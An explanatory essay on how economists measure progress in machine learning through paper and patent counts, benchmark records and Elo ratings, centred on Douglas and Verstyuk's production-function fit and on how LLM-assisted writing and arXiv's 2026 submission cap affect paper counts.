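# Papers, patents, benchmark records and Elo ratings as measures of progress in machine learning

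## Why progress in machine learning needs a stand-in measure

Machine learning is a branch of computer science in which programs acquire skills by adjusting themselves to data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all current artificial intelligence uses it. Research in the field requires computing power and researchers' time, and official statistics track both at least roughly. The research produces new knowledge, such as a cheaper way to train a model or the finding that a popular method fails at large scale. Nobody can observe how much knowledge a year of research yields, so economists who study the field use an output proxy, a countable series that stands in for the unobserved output. Papers and patents are the traditional proxies, and machine learning also has its own test scores and ratings.

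The choice of proxy matters because proxies grow at different speeds, and the answers to some large questions depend on those speeds. One question is how much faster the field would move with more computing power and the same number of researchers. Another is whether progress would accelerate sharply once AI systems did the research themselves, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

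### What a proxy has to do

The first difficulty in measuring progress is choosing a unit. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) notes that it is hard to say what units ideas come in. The paper settles this by convention, defining one idea as whatever raises productivity by a constant percentage on average, so that a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. It acknowledges that this definition is a convenience and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If the paper had defined an idea as a fixed absolute gain, the same history of exponential growth would contain more ideas every year.

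Software progress is also hard to measure directly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that most measures of efficiency are latent variables, which researchers infer through a model rather than observe. An improved algorithm may save a lot of computing on large problems but very little on small ones, and performance may rise sharply on a narrow test but hardly at all on a broad one. Any single number for software progress averages over these differences. Researchers can fix one level of performance and track how the resources needed to reach it fall, or they can fit a model that predicts performance from resources and extract an average. Erdil and colleagues find neither method completely satisfactory, but consider both better than having no information.

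The economist Zvi Griliches gave the problem a simple form. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, treats the number of patents as a constant multiple of new, economically valuable knowledge, plus an error:

proxy = a × (new knowledge) + error

A good proxy rises when knowledge rises and otherwise stays where it is. A patent count misses new knowledge when a laboratory keeps a discovery secret, and it rises misleadingly when a change in patent law brings in many more applications for inventions no better than before. Because knowledge can't be observed directly, nobody can measure the error by subtracting knowledge from the proxy. Griliches concludes that the quality of an indicator is impossible to judge without some model of how it relates to things people can observe. These are the money and people that went into research and the productivity or profits that came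 out later.

Economists faced this problem long before machine learning. According to Griliches, Jacob Schmookler hoped in the early 1950s that patents would explain the growth of total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that its measured inputs don't account for. He found little correlation between the two and eventually treated patents mainly as an index of inventive effort.

Measures of progress in machine learning fall into a few families. Paper counts track how many research publications appear in a year, and patent counts track the exclusive rights that governments grant for new devices and processes. Benchmark records track the state of the art, which is the best result so far on a given task and dataset. An index can combine thousands of these records; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, places models tested on different benchmarks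 on one scale. Language-model scores such as perplexity measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are inferred from wins and losses, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a fixed level of performance requires.

### The production function

To relate any of these series to the resources behind it, economists need a production function, an equation that gives output as a function of inputs. The most popular one is the Cobb-Douglas form, which Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, fit to six measures of progress in the field:

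Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, here the new knowledge produced over a period. K is compute capital, the stock of available computing power, measured in operations per second. L is labour, the number of people doing the relevant research. A is productivity, a multiplier for which there are no direct data.

The exponent α is an elasticity, the percentage rise in output when computing power rises by one per cent and the number of researchers stays fixed. If α is 0.2, one per cent more computing power yields 0.2 per cent more output, and one per cent more researchers yields 0.8 per cent more. For larger changes, the growth factor of each input is raised to the power of its exponent. Doubling computing power alone multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, while doubling the number of researchers alone multiplies it by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Doubling both doubles output, because the two exponents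 add up to one.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln Y = ln A + α ln K + (1−α) ln L

On this logarithmic scale, a series that grows at a constant rate is a straight line. Growth rates add up as the logarithms do, so the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of A, plus α times the growth rate of computing power, plus (1−α) times the growth rate of labour.

People often express a growth rate as a doubling time, the time a series takes to double at its current rate. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate, so a series that grows at 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years. Bloom and colleagues equate a doubling every two years with growth of around 35 per cent a year. That is correct for growth that compounds continuously, but the same series is 41 per cent higher at the end of each year than at its start. Either figure may appear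 in print for the same trend.

A is the only term without data, so its value is whatever makes the two sides of the equation balance, and any errors in the other terms end up in it. In an invented example with α again at 0.2, output grows by 10 per cent a year, computing power by 35 per cent and labour by 2 per cent. The inputs account for 7 + 1.6 = 8.6 points of growth, and the remaining 1.4 points go to A, which suggests that researchers are becoming more productive. But if the statistics missed some of the machines and computing power really grew by 42 per cent, the inputs account for all 10 points and productivity did not improve.

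The same thing happens in the study of whole economies. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, recalls Moses Abramovitz's description of this residual as a "measure of our ignorance". It includes effects that economists want to measure, such as those of better technology and organisation, but also measurement error, omitted inputs and the effects of choosing the wrong equation. Hulten adds that even a perfectly measured A would differ from technical change as most people understand it, because it captures only improvements that cost nothing. If a firm pays for research and the researchers are already in the labour count, their results count as part of labour's contribution.

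When a proxy is on the left-hand side, Douglas and Verstyuk also use A to adjust for scale and units, because a paper count and a chess rating have no common scale. A also absorbs any change over time in how the proxy relates to knowledge. If researchers start splitting each result into two papers, the paper count doubles with the same inputs, so the fitted A doubles too.

### The Jones law of motion

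The Cobb-Douglas equation relates one year's output to one year's inputs and has no explicit place for what researchers have already discovered. A second equation, which goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, makes the pace of progress depend on how far a technology has already come:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, which is now the level of technology. I is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort raises the growth rate at a given moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, perhaps because many of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 1, the same team achieves half the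 growth rate once the technology is twice as good.

Many models of economic growth set β to zero and λ to one, so that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption on American data and found that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had, if anything, slowed, which means β is greater than zero.

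The letter A thus has a different meaning in each equation, and the two are easy to confuse. In the production function, it is the productivity of research, meaning how much output a given quantity of machines and people produces. In the Jones equation, it is the accumulated result of research, and the closest equivalent to the production function's Y is dA/dt, the amount added per unit of time. One can rise while the other falls, as happened with computer chips. The density of transistors on a chip, a level of technology in Jones's sense, doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. Over the same period, Bloom and colleagues estimate, the productivity of the research behind it fell by about 6.8 per cent a year.

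Algorithmic efficiency is the usual choice for Jones's A in machine learning. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give one simple measure of it, the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. They add that a fuller account would also have to cover what models can do beyond predicting text.

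### Returns to research

The two exponents combine into a single number, r = λ/β, which Bloom and colleagues call the returns to research effort. Its meaning is clearest when effort and technology both grow at steady rates. The left-hand side of the Jones equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant as well, and that requires the upward pull of effort (λ times its growth rate) to cancel the downward pull of difficulty (β times the growth rate of technology). Rearranged, this gives

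r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

Erdil and colleagues estimate r for the American economy between 1948 and 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research inputs by 5.15 per cent, so r, the ratio of the two, is about 0.27. In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies productivity by 2^0.27, an increase of about a fifth.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort is a shortcut that can give a badly wrong estimate of r when growth is not steady. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, Erdil and colleagues used the volume of testing as their measure of effort. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted a version of the full equation to the same data, they got 0.825.

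Those two figures fall on either side of 1, which is the threshold that matters for AI research. If AI systems did all of the research, effort would grow in proportion to the level of technology. Replacing I with A in the Jones equation then gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty, and add the condition that no other bottleneck appears.

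Any error in the output series carries over into such estimates. If the measured growth of efficiency were twice the true rate, an estimated r of 1.5 would really be 0.75, and the forecast would change from acceleration to slowdown. Erdil and colleagues stress that no statistical technique can correct an analysis that uses the wrong measure of input or output.

### Measuring the fit

Researchers usually report how accurate an equation's predictions are with R². To calculate it, they divide the sum of the squared prediction errors by the sum of the series' squared deviations from its mean, then subtract the result from 1. Suppose a series takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Its mean is 5, so the deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and their squares sum to 20. An equation that predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7 misses the first and last values by one, so its squared errors sum to 2, and R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Perfect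 predictions would score 1, predicting the mean every time would score 0, and anything less accurate than that would score below 0. R² measures only how well the equation predicts the proxy, so it can be high even if the proxy tracks knowledge poorly.

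## One equation fitted to six measures

Many people in artificial intelligence believe that exponential growth in computing power explains most of the field's progress. Douglas and Verstyuk, of Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, asked how much computing contributes and whether anything else matters. They built one series for computing power and one for labour, put both into the Cobb-Douglas equation with α set at 0.20, and compared the result with six proxies for output.

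Douglas and Verstyuk posted their paper online on 29 January 2025. In December 2025 the economics catalogue RePEc listed no journal version of it and no work citing it, although such a catalogue can easily miss citations from computer science.

### How they measured computing power and labour

Douglas and Verstyuk built the series for compute capital, K, by dividing official figures for annual US private investment in computers and peripheral equipment by the price of computing power. If a billion operations per second cost $2, then $100 buys 50 billion operations per second, and if the price falls to $1, it buys 100 billion. The prices come from a table in a volunteer-edited online encyclopaedia. The table covers only scattered dates, so they interpolated between them on a logarithmic scale.

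They then added up the purchases of successive years and allowed for depreciation, the fraction of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year:

K(this year) = (1 − δ) · K(last year) + (1 − δ/2) · I

Here, I is the computing power that businesses bought during the year, and δ is the depreciation rate. New machines lose only half a year's depreciation, since businesses buy them throughout the year. With an old stock of 100 units, purchases of 80 and a depreciation rate of 40 per cent, the new stock is 60 + 64 = 124 units.

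The paper emphasises that falling prices account for nearly all the growth in K. Spending figures support this for the years after 2000. American businesses invested $103.2 billion in computers in 2000 and $105.8 billion in 2017, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment* series, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. For almost the same amount of money, they got vastly more computing power in 2017.

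Douglas and Verstyuk measure labour, L, by counting the people employed as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists" in American census records from 1970 to 2022. This headcount gives every researcher the same weight, regardless of ability. Douglas and Verstyuk defend it by noting that people in these occupations have earned a steady premium over the average American worker since 1970, which suggests that their skills relative to everyone else's haven't changed much.

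Most of these machines and many of these people have nothing to do with AI, but that doesn't matter as long as the proportions stay fixed. If AI research always used one per cent of American computing power, K would be 100 times too large in every year. The equation would then overstate output by a constant factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5, which a lower value of A would cancel. A changing proportion would distort the growth rate, and a constant A couldn't correct for that. Both inputs are American, while the databases of papers and patents cover the world, so research abroad would also have to grow at the same rate as research in the United States.

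### Why α is 0.20

The authors did not choose α to match the six measures. They took it from the accounts of the American research industry, using a standard result about firms in competitive markets. In the Cobb-Douglas equation, one more researcher adds (1−α) · Y/L to output. A firm that maximises profit keeps hiring until this addition is worth no more than the wage, so the wage equals (1−α) · Y/L. Multiplying both sides by the number of researchers gives

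total payroll = (1−α) · Y

Labour's exponent therefore equals the share of output that goes to employees. In official tables for 2017, the payroll of the "scientific research and development services" industry was about 80 per cent of its value added (the value of its output minus what it bought from other firms). That leaves 0.20 for α. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives about 0.45.

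In 1944, Jacob Marschak and William Andrews described a problem with estimating α by regression. Managers hire people and buy machines in response to changes in productivity that a statistician can't see. When a promising technique appears, A rises, and laboratories expand to exploit it. Output and inputs then rise together, so the regression attributes gains from the technique to the inputs.

A further difficulty is that infinitely many Cobb-Douglas functions fit the data when output, capital and labour all grow exponentially, as *Rethinking Growth* (2025) explains. Suppose computing power grows by 35 per cent a year, labour by 3 per cent and output by 7 per cent. If the exponents don't have to add up to one, 0.2 for computing and zero for labour reproduce the trend. So do 0.1 for computing and 1.17 for labour. The three series don't show which pair is right, so researchers need other information.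 According to *Rethinking Growth*, Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas implicitly used such information when they introduced the function in 1928, relying on estimates of labour's share of American manufacturing output between 1909 and 1918.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2023) estimated a production function for ideas from data on two computer vision tasks. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cost share as one way to estimate how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI. They would multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor for how much improving the AI counts relative to running more of it.

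Taking α from the accounts makes the test harder to pass, because nobody adjusted the exponent to improve the fit. But the number has weaknesses of its own, several of which Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge:

- Everything that doesn't go to employees counts as the contribution of capital. Some of it may belong to other inputs such as energy, so the authors regard 0.20 as an upper bound.
- The industry is much broader than AI. Its capital includes laboratories and instruments as well as computers.
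- One year's accounts have to serve for five decades, because the definitions of industries changed too much for a consistent series. In the economy as a whole, capital's share was lower several decades ago. If the same is true of research, the equation overstates growth in the early years.

The upper bound also depends on the choice of industry. A laboratory that trains large models probably spends a far larger share of its budget on computing than an average research firm does, so 0.20 could be too low for it. If computing power doubles every two years and labour stays constant, output doubles in ten years with an α of 0.20 and in about four and a half years with the economy-wide value of 0.45.

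### The six fits

Once K, L and α are fixed, the equation gives a curve of the same shape on a logarithmic scale for all six measures. That leaves only the average of ln A to estimate for each measure. Estimating it shifts the curve up or down to fit the middle of the data, but cannot make the curve steeper or flatter.

| Measure | What the series records | R² | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Patents found by a search for "artificial intelligence", per year | 0.93 | 25 |
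| Papers | Publications in a database's artificial intelligence category, per year | 0.88 | 26 |
| Chess Elo | Rating of the top chess program at the end of each year | 0.79 | 22 |
| ASOTA index | Improvements on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset | 0.73 | 14 |
| Language modelling | Best result on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text | 0.71 | 9 |
| Image classification | Best result on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs | 0.66 | 12 |

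The authors converted the measures to a logarithmic scale in different ways, and each R² describes the fit on that scale.

Only the counts of papers and patents cover the full period, and even those come mostly from this century. The paper uses one observation per decade before 2000 and one per year afterwards. Since the labour series starts in 1970, at most three of the 26 observations for papers date from before 2000. The sparse early data also weakens the paper's remark that the "AI winters", periods such as 1974 to 1980 when funding and interest collapsed, don't look like outliers. With one observation per decade, a six-year slump could go almost unseen.

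The growth rates differ more than the R² values do. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the full period. The benchmark measures, including the Elo ratings of chess programs, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years over the shorter spans for which data exist, a pace that would multiply them ten- to sixteen-fold in a decade. Since 2012, patents have grown as fast as the benchmark measures.

A single curve can't match both the slower rise of papers and patents and the faster rise of the benchmark measures. Papers and patents mostly lie above the curve in the early years and below it in the last decade, so the curve is too steep for them. The benchmark measures show the opposite pattern, most clearly in chess, so the curve is too flat for them.

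Douglas and Verstyuk don't claim to have settled the matter statistically. They point out that several decades of annual figures make a small sample, and that the figures aren't independent, since a year with many papers usually follows another such year. They give this as a reason for keeping the model simple, with one fitted number per measure.

They also mention a difficulty with measures that record a level. The equation treats Y as something researchers produce anew each year, as they do papers, but a benchmark record stands even if nobody works on the task. If computing power and labour both shrank for a year, the record would not fall, and the equation would imply a rise in productivity that had not occurred.

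### Why output grows five times more slowly than computing power

Douglas and Verstyuk's main argument is that the elasticity, α, explains why computing power doubles roughly every two years while papers and patents double every ten. At an α of 0.2, computing power that grows by 35 per cent a year adds 7 per cent a year to output, which is enough to double output in ten years. The ratio of the two doubling times is 1/α, or five.

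The calculation leaves out labour. Labour has an exponent of 0.8, so if it grows by 3 per cent a year, it adds 2.4 percentage points to annual output growth. Output then grows by 9.4 per cent a year and doubles in about 7.4 years instead of ten. Over half a century, it grows more than 100-fold instead of 32-fold.

Three per cent is a round figure, and growth in the number of computer workers has varied widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Information Technology Workers* gives 450,000 for 1970, 3.4 million for 2000 and 4.6 million for 2014. This group is broader than the study's and ranges from computer research scientists to support specialists, according to the Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology*. Its numbers grew by about 5.3 per cent a year from 1970 to 2014, but by 2.2 per cent a year after 2000. Douglas and Verstyuk report a similar slowdown in their series.

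| Growth of computing power | Growth of labour | Predicted growth of output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% a year | none | 7.0% a year | 10 years |
| 35% a year | 2.2% a year | 8.8% a year | 7.9 years |
| 35% a year | 3.0% a year | 9.4% a year | 7.4 years |
| 35% a year | 5.3% a year | 11.2% a year | 6.2 years |

The figure for computing power is also rounded and probably too low. In the price table, the price of a billion operations per second fell from $1,000 in April 2000 to about two cents in September 2022, halving about every 17 months. Falling prices alone give growth of 48 per cent a year. Before 2000, investment was rising too, with spending on computers growing by about 12 per cent a year between 1970 and 2000, according to FRED.

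So the match between 5:1 and 1/α depends on holding labour constant. With both inputs, the equation predicts faster growth than papers and patents have shown, which agrees with the pattern of errors in the fits. There are at least two possible explanations. The α of 0.20 may be too high. With computing power growing by 35 per cent and labour by 3 per cent, an α of about 0.12 would bring the doubling time back to ten years. Or research productivity may have fallen by about 2.4 per cent a year, which would fit the finding by Bloom and his colleagues that it has declined in other fields. The paper's data can't distinguish between the two. Douglas and Verstyuk mention a possible trend in productivity, but they mean growth rather than decline.

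The calculation helps to reconcile two of their conclusions that seem to conflict. They hold that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has been the main driver of progress, and also that people have underrated the importance of labour. Computing power has only a quarter of labour's elasticity, but it has grown at 35 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for labour, so it supplies about three quarters of the predicted growth. If the growth of computing power slows, more of any further progress has to come from researchers, so the authors see a greater need for skilled people.

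### AI's growing share of computing

The equation fits the benchmark measures worst. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest this may be partly because scores in language modelling and image classification have a ceiling, the ASOTA index keeps expanding as new tasks appear, and an Elo rating describes a program's strength relative to other programs. They also suggest that better algorithms unrelated to AI may raise benchmark scores more than they raise the number of papers.

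They give more attention to the possibility that K is wrong. K covers computers of every kind, and they assumed that AI research used a constant share of them. As a rough check on that share, they compared the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips used in AI, with total American investment in computers. The ratio was 1 per cent in 2001, 3 per cent in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022.

A rising share means that computing power for AI grew faster than K. The share rose from 3 to 18 per cent over twelve years, or about 15 per cent a year. At an α of 0.2, this adds 3 points to predicted output growth, raising it from 9.4 to 12.4 per cent and cutting the doubling time to 5.6 years. The improvement covers less than half the distance to a doubling time of 2.5 to 3 years.

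The ratio has since risen much further, to about 80 per cent. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026, and FRED puts American investment in computers at $270.7 billion in 2025. The ratio is not a true share, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and the investment figure covers only the United States. It may soon pass 100 per cent, because NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to July 2026 alone, more than double the figure a year earlier.

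Douglas and Verstyuk also consider a higher estimate of growth in computing power, based on work by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. The computing power used to train individual landmark models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If all computing power for AI research had grown at that rate, computing alone would have doubled output every 2.5 years. Douglas and Verstyuk note that this would improve the fit for the ASOTA index and every other measure except papers.

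The assumption is hard to accept, though. Doubling every six months for twelve years makes 24 doublings, while a stock that doubles every two years doubles only six times. AI's share of computing would have had to double the other 18 times, a rise of more than 260,000-fold. Since no share can exceed 100 per cent, it would have had to be below 0.0004 per cent in 2010. More likely, laboratories put a growing part of their computing power into single large models, in which case the training runs grew much faster than the total available for research.

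The paper describes a better estimate of AI's share as an important open question, and newer data only partly answer it. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated AI computing power in the United States from data centres' electricity use and the characteristics of their chips. It roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. At an α of 0.2, that pace would double output about every three years even with no growth in labour, close to the speed of the benchmark measures. But the estimate includes computing power used to serve customers as well as for research. Almost no data exist on how companies divide it between the two, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed an equal split. If computing power for research was growing more slowly than the rest, the equation would predict slower progress.

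Whatever the true figure is, AI's share has an upper limit, so Douglas and Verstyuk point out that increasing it can't make up for a slowdown in Moore's law forever.

### The comparison with scaling laws

As a check on α from a different direction, Douglas and Verstyuk compare it with scaling laws, which describe how the performance of a machine-learning model improves with the computing power that goes into training it. Researchers find these laws by experiment. They train a series of models of the same design with different amounts of computing power, measure how well each one performs, and fit a curve:

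performance = (training compute)^α′

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. In a common form of the law, prediction error falls as a power of each, with nearly equal exponents. The best use of a larger computing budget is then to increase both in the same proportion, so each grows with the square root of the budget. α′ is therefore about half the exponent for size or data alone.

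For a wide selection of models, α′ lies between 0.05 and 0.15. At 0.1, doubling computing power improves performance by about 7 per cent and a tenfold increase improves it by about 26 per cent. Douglas and Verstyuk find the similarity to their own 0.20 remarkable and count it as further evidence for the economic model.

They also list reasons why the two numbers might differ. A scaling law holds the model's design fixed and has no term for labour, while the economic equation covers the whole field, including researchers who use additional computing power to try out new designs. That extra use could well make α larger than α′. α also varies over time, and α′ varies between tasks and models.

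The agreement is looser than it looks, because a small difference between exponents makes a large difference to growth. If computing power doubles every two years and everything else stays constant, an exponent of 0.2 gives a doubling time of ten years, 0.1 gives twenty and 0.05 gives forty. Some reported exponents for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are as high as 0.6, well outside the usual range. Under the same assumptions, 0.6 gives a doubling time of about 3.3 years, much closer to the pace of the benchmark measures than the ten years that 0.2 gives.

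## The case for counting papers and patents

Douglas and Verstyuk got their two closest fits from papers and patents. Economists were counting both, mainly because the counts cover so much, for decades before anyone applied the method to machine learning. People have published papers and patents on artificial intelligence throughout the field's history, whereas a benchmark can't measure progress made before it existed.

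Long-running counts also allow comparisons with other sciences. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study of peer review, cites a 2010 estimate by Peder Larsen and Markus von Ins that scientific publications grew by 4 to 6 per cent a year over much of the twentieth century. At that rate the literature doubles every 12 to 18 years. The number of AI papers has doubled about every ten years, so the field has grown somewhat faster than science as a whole.

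Benchmarks measure improvement only on tasks that someone has turned into tests. Paper counts also include proofs, new datasets, cheaper training methods and reports that a popular technique doesn't work. They have no upper limit, whereas a model can't label more than 100 per cent of photographs correctly. A yearly count is also a better measure of Y, the output in the production function, than a standing record is.

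Each item has also passed a check by somebody other than its author. Journals and conferences send papers to reviewers, and patent examiners require an invention to be new, useful and not obvious. Patent applicants pay fees and usually lawyers, which discourages them from applying to patent inventions they consider worthless. Griliches says patent statistics remain appealing because they are available, are by definition related to inventiveness, and rest on a standard that changes only slowly. Despite many reservations, he calls them a unique resource for studying technical change. Three decades later, Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho (2021), in *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics*, described the uses and limitations of patent statistics as a core unresolved issue.

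Papers differ enormously in value, but Griliches's equation doesn't require them to be equal. If a thousand papers contain one important discovery on average, two thousand contain two, and the count tracks knowledge well as long as that average holds. The damaging objections to counting papers are therefore reasons why the average would change over time.

### Which papers to count

Douglas and Verstyuk counted the articles, conference papers, books and book chapters in the "artificial intelligence" category of Web of Science, a commercial database. Web of Science assigns categories to whole journals and conference proceedings, so the count includes everything in an AI journal but excludes machine-learning papers in general journals such as *Nature*.

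The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 102,000 English-language AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, a doubling time of about eight years. In 2024 the number grew by 6.3 per cent, and AI made up 40.9 per cent of all computer science publications. The data come from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. A program classifies each publication by comparing its title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer science topics. The report warns that volume does not measure quality.

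A third source is arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers, called preprints, without waiting for peer review. Volunteer moderators check submissions but don't referee them. Many preprints later appear in a journal or at a conference.

| Source | What the count includes | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, used by Douglas and Verstyuk | Publications in journals and proceedings classed as AI | Doubled about every ten years |
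| OpenAlex, used by Stanford HAI | English-language computer science publications that a program classes as AI | 102,000 in 2013; 258,000 in 2024 |
| arXiv, all sciences | Submissions in one month | 9,869 in September 2016; 40,363 in September 2026 |

The growth rate can change with the choice of venue, even within one database. Conferences published 36.6 per cent of AI papers in 2013 and 23.8 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Conference papers therefore rose from roughly 37,000 to 62,000, a doubling time of 15 years, compared with eight for all AI papers. Many of machine learning's best-known results appear at conferences, so an economist could reasonably prefer the slower series. Part of the difference may disappear later, because the database often lists a recent paper under a repository such as arXiv before recording where it was published.

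### Papers that cost less to write

Since late 2022, researchers have been able to draft papers with large language models. If a paper takes less work, researchers may publish results they would not have written up before, and the average paper would then contain less new knowledge.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. To recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, they had a model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with the originals. They counted each author as an adopter from their first such abstract onwards, and compared adopters' monthly output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted.

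Adopters posted 36.2 per cent more papers on arXiv than the comparison implied they would have otherwise. The increase was 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8 per cent on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences. Researchers with Asian names, many of whom probably write in a second language, generally had the largest increases, up to 89.3 per cent for one such group in biology. This suggests that writing had been an obstacle for them.

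These figures exclude the core AI subfields, which Kusumegi and colleagues left out so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort their results. Their way of dating adoption may also exaggerate the increase. The detector has four chances to flag an author who posts four papers in a month, so the apparent date of adoption tends to fall in a productive period. Critics found that the same rule produces a rise in output even with placebo adoption dates. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect and that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity. On the other hand, their data end in mid-2024, and the models available since then are far more capable.

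Even a moderate increase in output from language models would affect the growth rate of paper counts. Suppose half of all authors adopt language models over three years and each then writes 36 per cent more. Total output rises by 18 per cent, which adds about 5.5 percentage points to annual growth during those three years. A paper count that normally grows by 7 per cent a year would grow by 12.5 per cent and appear to double every five and a half years instead of every ten.

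The totals on arXiv have risen by much more than that. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris 2026), a statement on arXiv's blog, reports that the site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling had taken about seven and a half years. If an economist fitted the production function to this series, with computing power growing at 35 per cent a year and labour at 3 per cent, the inputs would account for 9.4 of the roughly 34 points of annual growth. The remaining 24 or so would be attributed to A, as if research had suddenly become far more productive.

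Some of that increase in productivity may be real. Boboris writes that AI tools make parts of research faster and easier, so some of the extra papers may report discoveries that would otherwise have come later. A count of papers can't separate easier discovery from easier writing. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) sets out a model in which the two affect the quality of papers differently. Where language models help researchers identify the best projects quickly, researchers become choosier about which ones to develop, and the average paper would tend to improve. Where language models mostly speed up writing and analysis, researchers may publish a larger fraction of what they investigate, and the average paper would tend to get worse.

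Evidence on quality is mixed. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and collaboration continued after 2022 without a clear break. The density of scientific terms kept rising. The topics of computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, and that trend slowed slightly. One exception was the number of papers in computer science and physics, which was already growing and appeared to grow faster after 2022.

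However, stable language is weak evidence of stable knowledge, because language models are good at producing the language of a typical paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing used to do better in peer review, but that among papers a language model had probably helped to write, the more complex ones did worse. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

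Removing AI-written papers from the count isn't practical, because nobody can identify them reliably. Liang et al. (2025) estimated from word frequencies that language models had modified up to 22 per cent of computer science papers by September 2024. With a different detector, *MELD* (2026) flagged 47 per cent of texts in arXiv's artificial intelligence category in January 2026 but only 30 per cent in June. The detector probably missed more AI-written text in June, since a third of users are unlikely to have given up their tools in five months. Models change, and authors learn to avoid words associated with AI. Bekkerman and colleagues found that use of "delve", once a well-known sign of AI writing, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

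Counting only papers that pass peer review helps to some extent. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) applied a detector of AI-written text to abstracts submitted to the leading conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Scores rose for all papers, but they were higher and rose faster among those that were not accepted. This suggests that reviewers stop a disproportionate share of the AI-written material. But if a conference accepts a roughly constant fraction of submissions, a flood of weak ones still increases the number of accepted papers.

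Little of this affects the fit that Douglas and Verstyuk reported. Their labour series ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so their R² of 0.88 for papers describes a period when people wrote almost all papers themselves. Anyone who extends the series to 2026 would need to justify treating a 2026 paper as equivalent to one from 2020. The computing power that language models use to write papers may also have raised α for this measure, but the equation holds α constant.

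### arXiv's limit on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while the site improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use advanced AI. Moderators had relied on a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers independently, but that limit was no longer clear. The 40,363 submissions in September also generated almost 9,000 support requests.

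The limit applies to all subjects combined, and submissions that arXiv rejects count toward it, according to a summary of the rules by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians. Papers that a co-author submits don't count. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting papers.

In October, the first month of its limit on submissions per author, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the policy, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Most authors never submitted more than two papers a month, so the limit directly affects only a small group.

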